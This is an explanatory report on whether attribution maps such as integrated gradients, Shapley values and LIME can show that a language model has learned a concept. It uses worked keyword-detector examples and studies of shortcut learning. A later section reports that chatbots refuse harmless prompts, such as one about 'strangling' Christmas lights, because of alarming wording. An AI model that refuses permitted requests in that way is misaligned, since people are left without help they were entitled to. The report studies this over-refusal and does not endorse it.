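# Can attribution maps show that a language model has learned a concept?

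## What an attribution map shows and what the claim about a concept says

An attribution map gives each word of a text a score that estimates how much the word contributed to one output of a language model. Software usually displays the map as the text itself with high-scoring words in a strong colour, often called a heatmap. Researchers compute these maps for models that write text and for models that classify it, for example as a threat or not, or as suicidal or not. When the highlighted words belong to some idea, such as "hurt" and "kill" in a message that a model has labelled a threat, readers often conclude that the model has learned the idea. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what the scores measure and on what it means for a model to have learned the concept of threat.

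### From a sentence to a coloured sentence

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that the model learned in training. The model's layers then mix these lists, so that what the model computes for "kill" depends on the words around it. At the end, the model multiplies its final list of numbers by a list of weights for each possible answer and adds up the products. That sum is the answer's logit, a score that can be any number. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 2 for "threat" and 0 for "no threat" give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

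An attribution map explains one output score, for one class at one step of the output, a limit that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) stress in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. A ten-token reply therefore has ten maps, which can differ. Likewise, the map of why a message scored high for "threat" is separate from the map of why it scored low for "joke".

The most direct way to get a score is to remove or cover a word and record how far the output falls. The other common way uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount. If raising one number in the embedding of "kill" by 0.01 raises the threat logit by 0.03, the gradient at that number is 3. The gradient is the limiting case of the first method when the change to the input shrinks towards zero, as *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) points out. In a simple example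 from their software library for attribution, a model that sorts sentences by emotion reads "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" and answers "joy", and the map puts most of the weight on "thrilled".

Researchers usually edit the raw scores before using them to colour a sentence. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) describe their edits in unusual detail in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They study a classifier of agency, the capacity to set goals and act on them. Its tokenizer splits "unmotivated" into three pieces, so they add the three scores together. In a sentence with positive agency overall, they set all negative scores to zero because readers might find them confusing. They also hide punctuation and every score below the average. In a phrase like "are not lazy", the word "not" tends to carry most of the score,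 so they use a separate grammar tool to merge it with its neighbours. These choices are reasonable for readability, but a reader who sees "not lazy" highlighted as one unit may think the classifier handled the negation, when the grammar tool joined the words.

### The inference, and who draws it

Written out in full, the argument from the map to the concept runs like this:

1. In texts that the model labels as threats, words such as "hurt" and "kill" have the highest scores.
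2. A high score means that the word contributed to the label.
3. People associate these words with threat.
4. A model whose output depends on words that people associate with threat has learned the concept of threat.
5. Therefore this model has learned the concept of threat.

Anyone can check which words the map highlights, and nobody disputes that "kill" has to do with threats. The attribution method is assumed to give high scores only to words that really contribute to the output, and tests can support or undermine that assumption. The weak point is the inference, seldom written down, that a model has the concept because it depends on those words. This inference fails for a keyword model, which depends on the words but only adds up a fixed weight for each one present.

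People also make this inference when they must vouch for a model that they cannot read directly. Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, trained and tested a classifier on 1,348 chats from a German crisis line for young people. They added attributions partly for clinical reasons and partly because the European Union's AI Act requires transparency. References to oneself, negations and absolutist language received high scores, and the team writes that the match with earlier research on suicidal language is "validating our results". But this kind of reading can support conflicting conclusions. In an invented sample chat, a misspelled phrase for "broke up" received a low score. The team first takes this as a sign that the model is robust to typing errors, then, among the study's limitations, cites the same chat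 as evidence that the model does not fully capture misspelled language.

In social science, Aghababaei and colleagues use attribution maps to learn which words convey agency, partly to build word lists for ideas that have no good measure yet. Auditors use the maps to learn what a filter reacts to. *HateBench* (2025), an audit of hate speech detectors, ranks words by their influence in 1,000 randomly chosen examples and finds many names of groups ("gay", "lesbian", "whites") near the top, along with belittling words such as "inferior". Developers use maps to find faults. Poché and colleagues give the example of a practitioner whose emotion classifier keeps making mistakes although the highlighted words look sensible. The cause is that two data sources number the emotions differently, which the highlighted words could not have revealed.

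AI-written commentary on attribution maps now makes this inference too. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reproduces one such commentary, on a heatmap for a sentence about the capital of France. According to the commentary, the token "of" ensured that the model "correctly identified the context", and an automatic check marks this statement as "Verified". For another statement in the same commentary, the recorded evidence is that the tokens' scores exceeded 0.16. A threshold like this can confirm that a score is high, but not what the model identified.

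### Three claims of rising strength

Distinguishing three claims clears up much of the confusion. The *influence claim* is that a particular word influenced a particular output. The *word-family claim* is that the model responds to a whole group of related words across many texts. The *concept claim* is that the model has learned the concept those words belong to.

They differ in what they commit a person to about text that the model has not yet seen. The influence claim commits them to almost nothing: if "hurt" influenced the label of one message, then changing "hurt" in that message should change the score, and other messages are a separate matter. The word-family claim implies that violent words will tend to push the threat score up wherever they occur. The concept claim implies that the score will go up where there is a threat, whatever the words. Suppose that a threat detector meets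 four new sentences:

| New sentence | Threat score if only violent words count | Threat score if the model has learned the concept |
|---|---|---|
| I will kill you. | high | high |
| See you on Friday. | low | low |
| My knees are killing me. | high | low |
| I know which school your daughter goes to. | low | high |

Most test sets consist of cases from the top two rows, where the columns agree. Good scores on ordinary tests and sensible maps therefore don't show which column describes a detector. The word-family claim and the concept claim can also both be true of one model. Violent words are good evidence of a threat, so a model with the concept would use them, but it would discount them when the context shows that no threat is being made.

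Maps support some of these claims much better than others. One map from a sound method is evidence for the influence claim. The word-family claim needs many maps, like those collected in *HateBench*, and even these are evidence only about words that occur in the sample. This is still far from establishing the concept claim, because a friendly sentence about lesbians contains the same group name as a hateful one. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a classifier that judges whether medical studies are methodologically rigorous. Two attribution methods both pick out words such as "randomized" and "blind". These words fit the idea of rigour, but the report of a badly run trial can contain them too.

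An attribution map also cannot show that a model lacks a concept. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) distinguishes what a model encodes from what it uses. A translation model, for example, may encode the grammar of a sentence without using it to translate. An attribution map concerns only what the model uses for a single output. If the map highlights irrelevant words, the model may still have learned the concept but not used it for that output.

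### What counts as having learned a concept

In this report, a model has learned a concept to the extent that its output reflects whether the concept applies, even when the wording changes. This includes texts that lack the usual words and texts that contain those words but where the concept does not apply. Learning a concept is therefore a matter of degree, and any claim about it is limited to a range of texts. A threat detector, for example, might identify threats well in English forum posts and badly in song lyrics.

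Existing definitions of the target categories already distinguish the concept from the words often used to express it. Perspective, a Google service that rates online comments, defines a threat as "an intention to inflict pain, injury, or violence against an individual or group", according to *Statistical Analysis of Perspective Scores on Hate Speech Detection* (2021). A writer can express such an intention without using violent words, and violent words can appear in comments that express no such intention. Test suites for hate speech make the same distinction. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) lists cases in which slurs reclaimed by members of the targeted group and abuse aimed at objects should not count as hateful, while direct threats against a protected group should.

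Other definitions include the characteristic words in the concept itself. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a variable inside the model paired with a "semantic card" for human readers. The variable helps produce the output, and people can modify it to change the model's behaviour. The card has a short label, a one-sentence description and a set of characteristic words. An attribution map that highlights "hurt" and "kill" matches the words on the card, which may be why such a map feels like proof. But the map gives no information about the internal variable, and it cannot show that the card describes the variable correctly. The paper makes that accuracy a separate condition. For example, a variable labelled "sports" may also carry hidden information about gender. Poché and colleagues define concepts more loosely,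 as interpretable features that the model uses in its computation.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) take a stricter view in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, starting from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They revisit the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a 2017 OpenAI model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They think the unit holds a machine concept that overlaps with human sentiment but probably differs from it in systematic ways. They would give it a new name so that researchers do not assume, without checking, that it matches the human concept.

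Some philosophers think that having a concept takes more than sorting things reliably. Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), held that a thinker who has a concept can combine it freely with their other concepts. For example, anyone who can think that the neighbour threatened the postman can also think that the postman threatened the neighbour. Robert Brandom, in *Articulating Reasons* (2000), compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot that makes the same sound at the same times. On Brandom's account, the parrot lacks the concept because it does not grasp what follows from something being red or what would count against it.

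The same model can count as having learned a concept under one of these definitions but not under another. A threat detector might have an internal variable that rises whenever a violent verb occurs and pushes the threat score up. Under Poché and colleagues' definition, the detector has a concept, because the variable is interpretable and the detector uses it. It also has one under the 2026 definition, provided that the card reads "violent verbs". A card that reads "threat" would be wrong, although both cards could list the same characteristic words and the attribution map would fit either. Under the working definition, the detector has not learned the concept of a threat, because it fails on the aching knees and the daughter's school. If engineers improved it until it passed such cases, it would meet the working definition but still not Brandom's, because a classifier that outputs one number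 cannot show what it would infer from a threat, and no attribution map could change that. The behavioural definition suits people who must decide whether to rely on a detector, because it concerns the texts on which the detector might fail.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An attribution map can be plausible or faithful, and readers easily mistake either quality for evidence of a concept. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, which can be false however sensible it looks. They warn about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not match how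 the program reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether a map looks right can only measure plausibility, because people who knew how the model reasoned would not need the map. Aghababaei and colleagues, who tested faithfulness separately, had three psychologists rate the highlights on 200 texts. The psychologists found most of the agentic passages correctly marked, with false alarms in about 20% of the texts. Before computing these figures, the team set aside 22 texts on which at least one psychologist thought the classifier had got the direction of agency wrong. This exclusion is understandable in a study of plausibility, but Jacovi and Goldberg would object to it in a study of faithfulness, because a faithful map should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

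They also doubt that any method will be faithful in every case, and propose asking instead whether a map is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input. But even a perfectly faithful map would not show whether the model has learned the concept. If a detector responds only to violent words, the faithful map of "I will kill you" highlights "kill", and that map is also plausible. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, makes the general point that attribution concerns which input the model used, not how the model processed it.

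A model that has the concept may still produce a map that looks poor. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) examined a model that predicts from discharge notes whether a patient's hospital stay was long. Across 20 notes, the most frequent high-scoring tokens included underscores, numbers and small words such as "no" and "and". The list looked medical only after the team filtered these out, which left "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" near the top. The team cautions that such filtering can discard words that make sense only in context. In a clinical note, "no" may be the most important word, since it separates "no pain" from "pain". Similarly, "I will kill you" is a threat and "They will kill me" is a cry for help, yet the two differ only in their pronouns, so a detector that had learned the concept of threat would have to depend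 on those pronouns.

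## Word association as the rival explanation

A detector can produce a sensible attribution map without having learned the concept of threat, using only lexical association, which links individual words to an output regardless of how the words combine. The simplest example is a keyword model, which gives each word a fixed weight. Few working systems are that crude, but anyone who uses a map as evidence that a model has learned a concept has to rule out something like it. A keyword model's maps are also easy to work out by hand.

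### A detector that only adds

Suppose that an online forum detects threats with a keyword model, which adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a threat logit. The forum treats any message with a logit above 1.5 as a threat. In this invented example, the weights are 0.1 for "I", 0.2 for "will", 2.0 for "hurt", 0.3 for "you", 0.5 for "tonight" and zero for words like "see", "my" and "knees". "I will hurt you tonight" scores 3.1, so the detector flags it. "I will see you tonight" scores 1.1 and gets through, but "My knees hurt tonight" scores 2.5 and is flagged. By the working definition, this detector has not learned the concept.

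As a formula, the detector computes

F(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 2.0x₃ + 0.3x₄ + 0.5x₅

where each x is 1 if the word is in the message and 0 if it is not. Now take three common attribution methods in turn.

The first is word removal. Removing "hurt" lowers the score from 3.1 to 1.1, so "hurt" gets 2.0, which is its weight. The same subtraction gives the weight of each of the other words.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for "no information". Here the baseline x′ is the empty message, with every x at 0. The method moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to the real message and averages the gradient along the way:

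score of word i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

For "hurt", the gradient is 2.0 at every point on the line, so the score is 1 × 2.0 = 2.0. The scores also satisfy completeness, which means they add up to the output for the message minus the output for the baseline, here 3.1 − 0.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To find the value for "hurt", we add the five words to an empty message one at a time, in each of the 120 possible orders, and average how much the score rises when "hurt" is added. In a keyword model the rise is 2.0 in every order, so the Shapley value is 2.0.

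All three methods therefore return the weights exactly, so "hurt" scores far higher than any other word. Most people would expect this map from a detector that had learned what a threat is. The numbers would change if the methods explained a probability instead of the logit, or used a baseline of filler words with nonzero weights, but "hurt" would still come first.

The agreement isn't specific to this example. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the score from removing a word is also an input multiplied by an average gradient. Word removal takes that average as one input changes, while integrated gradients takes it as all the inputs change together. When the gradient is the same everywhere, the two averages are equal, so the methods give the same score.

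*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) similarly describes fourteen methods as different rules for allocating effects to the inputs. It separates the effects that each input has on its own from interaction effects, which arise only when several inputs occur together and are absent in a keyword model.

A second invented detector shows what happens when there are some. It gives a score of 3.0 if "I", "hurt" and "you" all occur in the message, and 0 otherwise:

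| Word | Keyword model, all three methods | Combination model, integrated gradients or Shapley values | Combination model, word removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| will | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| hurt | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| you | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| tonight | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The combination model is still far from the concept of threat, but it is closer than the keyword model because it requires someone who does the hurting and someone who gets hurt. Its maps look less convincing than the keyword model's, with two pronouns as bright as the verb. The attribution methods also disagree about it. Word removal assigns a total of 9.0 points for a score of 3.0, because deleting any one of the three words removes the full 3.0. Agreement between methods suggests that a map isn't a quirk of one method. People sometimes also take it as a sign that the model has understood the text, but a keyword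 model produces perfect agreement, so agreement is no evidence for the concept.

### How much the expected map is worth

A piece of evidence favours an explanation only to the extent that it is likelier under that explanation than under its rivals. Bayes' theorem turns this into a multiplication:

odds after seeing the map = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the map if the model has learned the concept, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model has not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the expected map appears for 95% of detectors with the concept and 90% of detectors without it. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who started with even odds should now put the chance that the detector has the concept at about 51%, because if there were 100 detectors of each kind, 185 would show the map and 95 of those would have the concept.

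If only 10% of detectors without the concept gave the expected map, seeing that map would raise the probability that a detector has the concept from 50% to about 90%. The map's value as evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how often models that lack the concept would also produce it, which the map doesn't show.

More maps don't help much, because maps of one detector are not independent. A keyword model with a weight of 2.0 on "hurt" will tend to rank "hurt" first in every message that contains it, so after the first map, the other nineteen in a set of twenty are nearly certain to show the same result under either explanation. Twenty independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.06, would raise a 50% probability to about 75%, but twenty maps of one detector can't be counted that way.

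An unexpected map changes the odds more than an expected one. On the same numbers, 5% of detectors with the concept and 10% of those without it fail to show the expected map, so the ratio is 0.5 and a 50% probability that the detector has the concept falls to 33%. The ratio for the expected map could also be below 1. If detectors with the concept tend to spread their scores over pronouns and verbs, as the combination model does, then a map on which "hurt" scores far above every other word is more typical of a keyword model. Moving the odds a long way takes an observation that is much more likely under one explanation than the other, such as the effect of editing the text or a comparison with a keyword model trained on the same data.

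The 90% figure would be far too high if models without the concept mostly used something else instead, such as message length. So it matters what trained models have relied on.

### What older models relied on

The best-known cases are now history. They concern small networks and BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines a classifier of toxic comments at Jigsaw, a Google unit, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. To test for this bias, the team inserted identity words into templates to make 77,000 short sentences, half of them toxic ("I hate all ...") and half harmless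 ("I am ..."). They then added 4,620 harmless passages containing the identity words overrepresented in toxic comments and retrained the classifier. A measure of how unevenly false alarms were spread across those words fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it.

The repair barely changed the classifier's score on the ordinary test. On held-out comments, the chance that it would rank a toxic comment above a harmless one was 0.960 before the repair and 0.959 after. Someone who had only that score and some maps of hateful comments in which slurs and group names stood out would have had no reason to suspect the first version.

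In the second case, the cue words came from the people who wrote the examples. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and pairs of neighbouring words. Nobody can know whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, yet the classifier got 67% right on SNLI, where always choosing the most common answer gives 34%, and about 53% on MultiNLI.

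Workers had often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" to write contradictions. In SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, "cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The team then divided the test questions into those the word counter got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93% on the first group and 73% on the second. It clearly benefited from the cues, but 73% is still far better than guessing among three answers, so it also used something other than cue words in the hypotheses.

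Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT's performance collapsed more completely when word cues were removed. Their task gives a claim ("Google is not a harmful monopoly") and a reason ("People can choose not to use Google"). The model must choose the assumption that connects them, either that other search engines don't redirect to Google or that they all do. BERT's best run got 77% right, three points below the average for people without training. But in 64% of the questions only one of the two assumptions contained "not", and choosing that one was right 61% of the time. Given only the two assumptions, BERT's best run still reached 71%. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every question with the claim negated and the correct answer reversed, so that no word in the assumptions could favour either answer. BERT's best result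 fell to 53%, barely above chance, and they concluded that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

An attribution map that highlighted "not" would have looked convincing here, because the logic of these arguments depends on negation. But BERT wasn't strictly a keyword model. On the questions that were easy for it, it relied less on "not" than simpler models did, which Niven and Kao take as a sign that it had learned when to ignore the word and use other cues. The rival explanation therefore has to include combinations of surface cues, which a sum of fixed weights cannot capture.

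Maps can help people catch a shortcut when the word is visibly out of place. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive, using reviews that sometimes contained a rating such as "8/10". Changing the rating in 100 test reviews to the opposite extreme reversed the model's prediction in 38% of them. Integrated gradients placed a number from 1 to 10 among the five highest-scoring tokens in 78% of the reviews. A person who sees "8" highlighted can tell at once that the model is relying on the rating. Seeing "hurt" highlighted in a threat detector gives no such warning, because the word belongs in a threat even when the model is using it as a shortcut. The same study notes that attribution maps may also fail to reveal patterns spread over a whole text, such as a model predicting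 that a premise implies a hypothesis whenever the two share most of their words.

### What newer systems rely on

The problem Dixon and colleagues described persisted seven years later. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent over five million queries in 2024 to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw. They computed Shapley-based maps for the texts each service misjudged. On one dataset, 26 of the 50 word groups that contributed most to false alarms by Google's language service were identity terms. That service also flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of which were hateful. Replacing identity words with names of majority groups in otherwise identical sentences confirmed that the identity words themselves raised the scores, most consistently for LGBTQIA+ terms.

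The services also made the opposite error when the usual words were missing. Jigsaw's Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, but it missed 75% of the hateful ones. Friendly words such as "lucky" and "health" were among those that lowered the scores of the statements the services missed. A keyword model would make both kinds of error. However, when two of the researchers sorted a sample of false alarms by cause, neutral sentences with an identity word made up 15% to 27% at four of the services, compared with 6% at Perspective.

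Chatbots show something similar when they refuse harmless requests. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, wrote 340 safe prompts that contain alarming words, including a question about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of them. For Qwen2-VL, a smaller model that also handles images, combining the results for each type of prompt gives an overall rate of 27.4%. The paper's text gives 57.2%, but that is the rate for role-play prompts alone.

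The team also computed attribution maps for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared them with the words that annotators marked as likely causes of refusal. Shapley-based scores picked out the marked words with an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients with 0.76 and masking single words with 0.71. Since the annotators marked the words they expected to matter, these figures measure plausibility more than faithfulness. They still matter for the likelihood ratio, because the map that people expect from a model that recognises danger can also appear when there is no danger.

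*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tests this more directly in eight recent open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that left the request unchanged. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error. If a model's refusals depended on the concept of a harmful request, the synonym would not have changed its answer. But the researchers looked for the most influential word in each prompt, and even replacing that word lowered refusals by only 3 points in the least sensitive model.

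Reliance on wording can also extend beyond single words. The harmful requests used in safety training also contain harmless phrasing that a model may come to associate with refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to legally get documents out of an office filing cabinet. The researchers reworded such questions in three steps, each less similar to the original training examples, and the refusal rate fell as the similarity did. No word in the filing-cabinet question is alarming, so a reader who looked for threatening words on its map would probably find none and might wrongly conclude that wording played no part.

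### Evidence against a pure keyword account

Current language models probably use context but give some words too much influence, to a degree that varies by model and topic. These studies don't show that they are keyword models. The safe prompts of Yuan and colleagues include 25 requests for definitions or facts about dangerous things, such as the chemical composition of sarin gas, and all four models they tested answered every one. A model that added up fixed word weights would need very odd weights to refuse the Christmas lights prompt because of "strangle" but answer the one about sarin.

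In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) tried to measure how much word cues matter in one setting. Four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters filled in a missing name in a sentence, such as the river that a bridge crosses. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, predicted which of 16 relations, such as "crosses" or "child", the sentence expressed. It used the activations from just before the name appeared and was trained on only five examples per relation. They then divided the probe's decision among the words of the text, which gave an attribution map of the probe.

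When the relation was "crosses", the word "crosses" scored high, as it should. So did "bridge", which often occurs with this relation but does not express it, since a sentence about a bridge may concern its architect. To see how common this was, Popovič and Färber used the example sentences to calculate which words were typical of each relation. They counted an error as strongly aligned with word cues if the words' rankings by attribution and by typicality had a correlation of at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive attribution fell on typical words. Between 5.3% and 7.7% of the errors met both conditions, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that word cues may contribute to the probe's decisions but are not the main driver.

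The result is good evidence against one version of the rival explanation, in which the probe makes most of its mistakes by matching a sentence's general vocabulary to that of the examples. It is much weaker evidence against a version in which the probe depends on one or two words, because a rank correlation counts every word in the text, including those that hardly matter. Suppose a text has 30 words and both rankings put "bridge" first but are otherwise unrelated. The expected correlation is then 3/31, or about 0.10, well short of the required 0.30. Popovič and Färber report averages between 0.095 and 0.115. Their texts vary in length, so these averages do not show that single words drove the probe, but the count could easily have missed a probe that responded only to "bridge". The keyword model for "I will hurt you tonight" also puts one word far above the rest.

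The count also covers only errors. Word cues usually work, and a probe that correctly answers "crosses" because it found "bridge" makes no error. Across relations, the probe was more precise where the example sentences had similar wording, as one would expect if shared words helped it. Typical words also had to occur in the handful of example sentences, so a cue such as "viaduct" would not count if it was missing from them. The other condition concerns the share of attribution. On average, 48% to 49% of the positive attribution fell on typical words, but one can't say whether that is a lot without knowing what share of all the words were typical.

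Finally, as Popovič and Färber say, the scores explain the probe's decision, not the language model's computation. Even if the probe made no use of "bridge", the language model might still have relied on that word to recall the river's name.

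## Choosing the method, the output to explain and the baseline

A map of Popovič and Färber's probe and a map of the language model underneath it would explain different things. Two maps of the same model can differ just as much, because whoever computes a map has to choose a method, an output to explain and usually a baseline. Attribution software has defaults for all three, so people often make these choices without noticing. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, which they want researchers to state next to every map.

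### Six methods and the questions they answer

In the formulas below, F(x) is the output for a text x, xᵢ is the embedding of word i, and gᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. In practice, xᵢ and gᵢ each contain several hundred numbers, but two are enough for an example.

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a word's embedding. It condenses the gradient into a single number in one of two ways:

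L1 norm = |gᵢ₁| + |gᵢ₂| + …

L2 norm = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + …)

If the gradient at "hurt" is (3, −4), the L1 norm is 7 and the L2 norm is 5. Neither norm can be negative, so a high score does not show whether the word raises or lowers the output. Some researchers average the entries instead, which gives −0.5 here, but then positive and negative entries cancel, and a word that matters a lot can score close to zero.

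Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

score of word i = gᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + gᵢ₂xᵢ₂ + …

If the embedding of "hurt" is (2, 1), the score is 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2. This score estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

That assumption fails wherever the output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so both gradient methods give a score of 0, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradient over m steps on the way from a baseline b to the text:

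score of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · average of gᵢ at the points b + (k/m)(x − b), for k = 1, 2, …, m

On the way from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output. The paper found 20 to 300 steps enough for most models and advises checking that the scores add up to the change in output to within about 5%. A more accurate sum does not necessarily mean a better map. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) increased the number of steps from 50 to 250 on a BERT model, and the average error in the sum fell from 0.304 to 0.055. But comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when the top-scored words are removed, rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

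Word removal needs no gradients:

score of word i = F(x) − F(x without word i)

Removing a word can mean deleting it, setting its embedding to zero or replacing it with a mask token, and a model may respond differently to each.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, hides many words at once. The software makes hundreds or thousands of copies of the text, each with a random selection of words hidden, and runs the model on all of them. It then looks for the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

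sum over copies of closeness × (F(copy) − w₀ − w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ − …)²

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible in the copy and 0 if it is hidden, and copies closer to the original text count more. The word weights are the map's scores, so a LIME map is a keyword model, and would be one even if the detector had learned the concept perfectly. It is the keyword model that best approximates the detector on variations of a single message.

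The Shapley average over all orders of adding the words can also be written as a sum over selections of words. With n words in the text, N as the set of all of them and v(S) as the output when only the words in S are present, the formula is

score of word i = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized these values in machine learning under the name SHAP. A 20-word message has more than a million possible selections of words, so software usually estimates the values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes two common ways to do this: sampling selections, and fitting a weighted linear model much as LIME does.

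The formula doesn't specify how to compute v(S), and a language model needs something in place of the hidden words. Software can replace them with a fixed reference, with words from randomly chosen texts, or only with words that fit the visible ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the second and third options give the same result only when the features are independent, and words in a sentence never are. After "I will hurt", a random filler might be "cheese" and a fitting one "you", and a threat detector may well score the two messages differently.

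A small invented detector shows how much the choice of method matters. It outputs 1 if a message contains "hurt" or "kill" or both, and 0 otherwise. As a formula, it computes the smaller of 1 and h + k, where h and k are 1 when the words are present. The message contains both words, and the baseline is a message with neither:

| Method | Question it answers | Score of "hurt" and of "kill" |
|---|---|---|
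| Gradient norm | How sensitive is the output to a tiny change in this word? | 0 each |
| Gradient times input | How far would the output fall if the word shrank to zero and the gradient stayed the same? | 0 each |
| Word removal | How far does the output fall if only this word goes missing? | 0 each |
| LIME | Which fixed weights best imitate the model on copies with hidden words? | between 0 and 0.5 each |
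| Integrated gradients | What does the word contribute as all the words grow in together from the baseline? | 0.5 each |
| Shapley values | What does the word add on average, over every order of adding the words? | 0.5 each |

Only these two words affect the detector, yet three of the six methods give both of them a score of zero. Word removal gives zero because either word is enough on its own, so removing one changes nothing. In the earlier combination model, the same method assigned too many points. The LIME scores depend on the closeness setting. They are 0.5 if every copy counts equally, and they approach zero as copies with both words hidden count for less.

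Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree either. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* considers a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one and so sets the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. The paper proposes integrated gradients but concedes that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

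### The same word at the top, at the bottom and in the middle

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to a BERT model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one sentence, the token "eastwood" has the highest score under the L2 gradient norm, the lowest under gradient times input and LIME, and a score in the middle under integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the model has linked certain names to a positive or negative label could therefore find support for that suspicion or a refutation of it, depending on the method.

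Some of this conflict may be only apparent, because the gradient norm ignores direction. A word that pushes hard against the predicted label can be at the top of a ranking by norm but at the bottom of one that counts such a push as negative. This can't explain the middling score from integrated gradients, which also distinguishes positive from negative contributions.

The sentence is not an unusual case. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They think that asking which of two maps is correct is usually the wrong question, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties a person wants the scores to have. This goes too far for anyone with a definite purpose. A moderator who wants to know whether a message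 would have got through without the word "kill" should remove the word and check the result. For dividing a score among words that may duplicate one another, removal is a poor choice and Shapley values are better.

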